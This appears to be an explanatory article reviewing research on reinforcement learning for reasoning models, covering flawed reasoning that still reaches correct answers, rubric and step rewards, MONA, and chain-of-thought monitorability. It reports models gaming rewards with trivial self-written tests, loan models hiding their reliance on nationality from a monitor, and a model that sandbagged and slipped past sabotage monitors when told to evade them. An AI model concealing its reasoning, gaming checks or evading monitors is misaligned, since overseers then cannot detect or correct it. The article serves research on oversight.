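Wen and colleagues measure whether a trace is sound, and Yu and colleagues measure whether the model uses it and whether a reader can follow it to an answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats soundness and the model's reliance on the trace as separate properties, which it calls validity and faithfulness. A model that already knows the answer to the pen problem could write a correct solution without relying on it, while a model that does rely on its written arithmetic could be using a false line.

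The experiments also use very different models and tasks. One set uses a 32-billion-parameter base model on competition mathematics, where few models can produce the answer without extended working. The other uses small instruction-tuned models on puzzles, many of which the network can learn to solve directly. Both results can therefore be right, since RLVR may make reasoning sounder when the answer depends on it and let the trace become less sound when it doesn't. Testing this would require all three measurements on the same models and tasks, which neither paper provides.

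Wen and colleagues disagree more directly with Ding and colleagues, since both groups measured the same property on the same problems. But they agree that about 30% of correct answers still had flawed reasoning late in training.

### Miracle steps

To identify those flaws, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 9,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only the answer, and four annotators classified the false positives.

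| Flaw | Count |
|---|---|
| An operation used without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by $x$ when $x$ might be 0 | 34 |
| An invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| A general rule inferred from a few cases | 21 |
| A miracle step | 21 |
| An unproven assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| An error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

A miracle step is a jump to the correct result with no derivation. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the correct pair, tested it for $n = 1$ and declared it the only solution. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) likewise found that, in olympiad solutions marked by people, proof by example and trial and error were more common when the solution included a final answer.

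To see where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers during pretraining. They note that the link is only a correlation, and that the model may instead have rough methods for narrowing down the answer.

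### Rubrics and penalties

Their remedy is a reward based on a rubric, a list of things that a sound solution to a particular problem must do. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the rubric, which is meant to accept any valid method. A 4-billion-parameter grader then scores the solution against the rubric from 0 to 10, and this score replaces the answer reward.

Mang and colleagues tested models trained with the answer-only and rubric rewards on the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts per problem. The answer-only model found a correct answer for 57.9% of the problems, but found a solution that Gemini accepted as sound for only 26.7%. The rubric-trained model reached 83.9% and 62.6%. It also made fewer miracle steps (50, down from 175) but more harmless slips (118, up from 67), perhaps because its solutions were longer and more detailed.

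The grader detected false positives with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model given only general instructions and 0.38 for a process reward model. However, 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10 were flawed. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the grader's training scores and judged the final solutions. A human check found no sign that Gemini's judgements were biased towards the rubric-trained model, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from a much stronger model.

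Ding and colleagues argue that flawed solutions are useful early in training, when the model can't yet produce sound ones. Treating them as failures raised final accuracy in their trial but slowed early progress. Their method, FAPO, instead gives a sound correct solution a reward of 1, a flawed correct one 0 and a wrong one −1. GRPO then changes the sign of the flawed solution's advantage automatically:

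| Sound | Flawed | Wrong | Average reward | Advantage of a flawed solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.50 | +0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.25 | −0.30 |

The switch happens when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. FAPO reduced the share of solutions with flawed reasoning during training and improved results on the AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Because it relies on a trained grader to find flaws, it also risks rewarding those the grader misses. Ye and colleagues saw a related limit with their filter, PROF, whose accuracy rose and then fell as the grader chose from a larger pool of attempts.

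### Which tasks reward flawed reasoning

Whether training favors flawed reasoning depends mostly on how often that reasoning reaches the right answer. Suppose a fifth of a model's traces are sound, and these succeed 90% of the time. The table shows the results for three hypothetical kinds of unsound trace. The last column assumes that each round of training reweights the traces in exact proportion to their success rates.

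| How unsound traces get the answer | Success rate | Flawed share of correct answers | Growth in the odds of a sound trace per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess from 1,000 numbers | 0.1% | 0.4% | 900-fold |
| Random guess from four options | 25% | 53% | 3.6-fold |
| Memorised answer | 90% | 80% | None |

Multiple-choice questions are therefore a poor source of reward at first, but training on them can still favour sound reasoning. Training can't do this when the model has memorised the answers, because sound reasoning is then no more likely than flawed reasoning to pass the answer check. The AIME is more vulnerable to guessing than the first row suggests, since models guess its answers far better than chance. New problems avoid memorisation, which may be why the trained model's lead on CoT-Pass@K was largest on the 2025 AIME, released after the base model's training data ended.

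Programming tasks are hard to solve by guessing, but the tests that check them can miss errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong program. Random errors in a reward tend to average out over training, but a missing test is worse in principle because it lets the same wrong program pass every time. The paper compared training on a leaky set of tests with training on a stricter one, under an analysis plan fixed in advance. Wrong programs earned rewards, but their share stayed flat, and the models improved under both sets of tests. Evidently, a loophole can persist through training without being exploited more often, at least when the model can also write correct programs.

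## Whether to reward the reasoning at all

Rubrics and penalties for flawed solutions train a model's reasoning directly, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers should do this. Some want people to approve each step, so that results come from a process people understand. Others want to leave the reasoning unrewarded. It may reveal that a model is cheating or pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, and a model trained to write acceptable reasoning may stop revealing this.

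### The case for supervising steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general argument in *The spectrum* (2022), from the research organisation Ought. Ought wanted AI to help with questions such as whether a person should take iron supplements. A system could search for studies, check whether each is a randomised trial on similar people, discard the unreliable ones and summarise the rest. A supervisor can judge each of these steps without knowing whether the supplements work. Ought calls such a system process-based. An outcome-based system learns as a whole from its final results.

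Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to supervise a model's process rather than its outcomes. For some important questions, such as the effects of a policy over several decades, nobody can wait for the outcomes. When outcomes are available, a capable system may learn to raise the measured result by corrupting the measurement. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to have the same grounds for trusting AI that engineers had for trusting the James Webb Space Telescope. The engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, without having watched similar telescopes succeed.

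They also saw why developers might not choose this approach. Training a whole system on one measure almost always improves that measure, but the parts change until nobody can interpret them separately. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. The later success of RLVR fits that pattern.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented the results of Lightman and colleagues as support for supervising steps. It said that rewarding each correct step trains a model to write reasoning that people endorse. It also reported a negative "alignment tax" in mathematics, meaning the safer method performed better, but said nobody knew whether this would hold in other fields. However, Lightman and colleagues didn't use step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't test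 whether it would learn to write reasoning that people endorse. In later experiments, training on step scores had mixed effects on accuracy.

### Approval instead of later reward

Scoring individual steps gives people little control over a process if the reward for a later step also trains the earlier ones. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader scores the tests for being valid and correct, and the model earns a separate reward when the program passes them.

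| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on its own reward plus the rewards that follow, so it favours the trivial tests, whose only advantage is that they make the next step easy. The step score doesn't prevent this, because trivial tests can be valid.

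Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove the later rewards from the calculation. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of

$$r_i + \sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$ and $\gamma$ is a discount, at most 1, on later rewards. MONA maximises only

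$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. In the example, both sets of tests score 0.9 under MONA, so training doesn't push the model towards the trivial tests, even if the overseer never notices the problem.

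When approval is the only reward for a reasoning step, no later reward favours useful steps over true but irrelevant ones. The overseer therefore has to judge whether each step is true and predict whether it will be useful.

Most of the step-scoring methods in earlier sections, including VPS and PROGRS, train on later rewards, so they can still reward a model for a step that sets up a later gain. Supervised Reinforcement Learning is an exception when used without RLVR, because each of its exercises ends after one action.

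### Loan decisions without nationality

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on artificial loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewrite. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. A model could therefore get more reward by conveying nationality in the rewrite.

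The researchers trained five models with ordinary reinforcement learning and five with MONA, using the same rewards. Both kinds of model kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of 1. But the ordinary models made better decisions than anyone could make without knowing the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the original applications, these models' scores fell sharply, so their decisions depended on it. The MONA models scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and the change didn't affect them.

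The experiment shows that a model can satisfy a monitor without following the intended process, but not that the monitor caused the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary models still used nationality without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model tended to avoid the subject even before training.

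The result depended on where the approval came from. In another version, a frozen model completed the task after each rewrite, and the approval was based on whether its decision was correct. The decisions again came to depend on nationality, even though MONA ignored all later rewards. Math-Shepherd similarly uses sampled completions to score a step by what happens after it. Such scores may therefore be good for accuracy but unsuitable for this kind of oversight, because they bring the outcome back into the approval.

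### What an overseer can't judge

An overseer won't approve a step they don't understand, however well it would work. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find a move like the one that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in a 2016 match, which baffled top players at the time and later proved brilliant.

The drawback could also appear in ordinary work. Suppose a research agent proposes, after weeks on a project, to repeat one measurement at a lower temperature. Its reasons may be spread over hundreds of earlier observations, and the overseer might have to redo much of the project to understand them. The overseer also has to rank a useful measurement above many others that are equally sensible but would lead nowhere. Ranking is hardest for steps meant to find something out, because their value depends on what they find.

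Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is easier than making one, and that an overseer can get help from a prediction market or a team of researchers. The approval can also be imperfect. In a small simulated world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole, training could still work with very noisy approval if it also counted rewards from some of the following steps. Counting more steps generally makes an agent more capable but gives it more opportunity to game the reward.

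A model that earns less training reward can still be more capable. In Farquhar and colleagues' test-writing task, models trained with MONA earned less reward than ordinarily trained models but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests. Ordinary training had raised the score by making the tests easier. The researchers still expect MONA to reduce capability when the reward is accurate, and in 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time.

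Approval also rewards whatever persuades the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but the model still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step. Letting the model explain its proposal helps the overseer judge it but gives the model more opportunity to mislead. Still, a misleading case for one step is probably less dangerous than a plan spread over many steps, because training doesn't reward the model for anything that happens after the approval.

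That defence gets weaker as steps get longer. If a model thinks for hours before each proposal, the overseer approves only a small part of its work. The model could also come to care about later results without being rewarded for them, because caring about results may help it propose steps that overseers like. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee anything about a model's aims. They recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

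### Leaving the trace unrewarded

On the opposing view, the trace is evidence about the model, and a person or another model reads it for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can work far better than watching only actions and outputs. Monitorability is how reliably such a reader can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from what the model writes and does.

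Many researchers worry that developers could lose this evidence. In July 2025, 41 researchers from AI companies and research institutions called monitorability fragile in a joint paper and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it (Galetti, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, 2026). Penalising unwanted thoughts has led models to stop writing them while the behaviour continued. A developer who reads only the text may be unable to tell this from a real improvement.

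The argument requires the trace to reflect how the model reached its answer, which answer-only training doesn't guarantee. The reasoning itself can be wrong. If a model writes that 25% of 72 is 20 and no grader has scored that line, the false line shows where its calculation went wrong.

Part of the case for supervising steps also holds when the trace is left unrewarded. In an agent task, an overseer could approve each proposed action without reading the private reasoning that led to it. MONA allows this because its steps can be whole actions instead of lines of a trace. This arrangement gives up some of what Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted, since people would approve the plan without reviewing the thinking behind it.

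### How rewards on answers reach the trace

GRPO applies the reward for the answer to every token of the trace, so training affects the trace even when the grader doesn't see it.

A developer could compute the update only from the answer's tokens, but this wouldn't isolate the reasoning trace from the reward, because the same weights produce both. If the reward favours answers that sound confident, for example, the model's traces may begin to sound more confident too, even where it has good reason for doubt.

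Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that researchers have observed such spillover. It also notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models to imitate text from earlier ones, which could pass on uninformative reasoning. It warns against focusing too much on graders that see the trace, since either effect might matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

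### What the developers report

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published "initial guidelines" for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitoring. The guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

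OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI has also released many of its tests so that other developers can report comparable results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, argues in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that developers must be able to show they would detect it if a model reasoned about subverting them.

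OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

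Earlier models had very little control over their traces. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking could follow instructions about how to write its trace, such as avoiding a certain word, in only 0.3% of traces 10,000 characters long. OpenAI's overview doesn't give a comparable figure for Astra. According to Astra's system card, which Gizmodo quotes, just telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its trace disproportionately.

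OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if Astra's traces reveal less, having fewer flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour.

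Nobody outside OpenAI can say from these results why monitorability fell. The Stack quotes OpenAI employee Tomek Korbak as saying the company was still investigating. Galetti, a newspaper columnist, suspects an architecture that passes intermediate results through the network several times before writing a token, but this is conjecture. Astra came out before OpenAI published its guideline on graders, so its results don't show whether the guideline works.

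Anthropic seems to have a similar aim, since Redwood Research says the company exposed reasoning traces to training by accident. This happened in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar and colleagues advise developers who train on a monitor's score to keep later rewards from reaching the monitored step, unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. This is researchers' advice, not a statement of company policy.

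### How much checking might cost

Partial supervision has to balance improving the reasoning against keeping the trace informative. The risk that checking a step will reduce what the trace reveals probably depends on what the check rewards. A program that checks "25% of 72 is 18" rewards correct calculation. A grader that marks down "I'll guess 54" discourages guessing, but it equally discourages the model from disclosing that it guessed.

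Supervising only some of the text might preserve more of this evidence. For example, a developer could score a final write-up but not the exploration behind it. Training on that score would still put pressure on the exploration, because the same weights produce both. The update might also train the unscored text directly, as it does with the monologue in Supervised Reinforcement Learning.

Researchers have measured the benefits of checking much better than the drawbacks. Kim and colleagues, for example, showed that VPS made calculations more reliable, but they didn't test whether a monitor could still use the traces to detect unwanted behaviour.

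The best evidence on how rewarding the reasoning affects monitorability in widely used models comes from OpenAI's accidental grading of traces, which Redwood Research reviewed. Graders that could see the trace scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI found that access to the trace had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability, but it didn't retrain the Thinking model.

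This evidence makes a large effect unlikely but could miss a narrow one. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses reward only in those, which would be about 15 attempts in a million (the review gives 150, but its own percentages imply 15). The model might learn to leave out these mentions without any visible change in its average monitorability. That would matter even if monitors could still catch harmful actions, because developers would miss a warning about the model's goals.

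Even a tiny share of a very large training run can be a lot of training. OpenAI's evidence doesn't rule out that letting the grader see the trace changed 1% of the affected scores. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have covered ten trillion tokens, which would mean the attempts with changed scores contained 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded traces, nearly all with more affected samples than its released models had, and the properties it measured didn't change substantially. However, rare admissions of bad intentions may change faster or slower under training than common features of a trace.

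Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. It tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress signs of misaligned goals. These are one reviewer's judgements about accidental grading in a small share of attempts, so they are weak evidence about methods that deliberately score the trace in every update.
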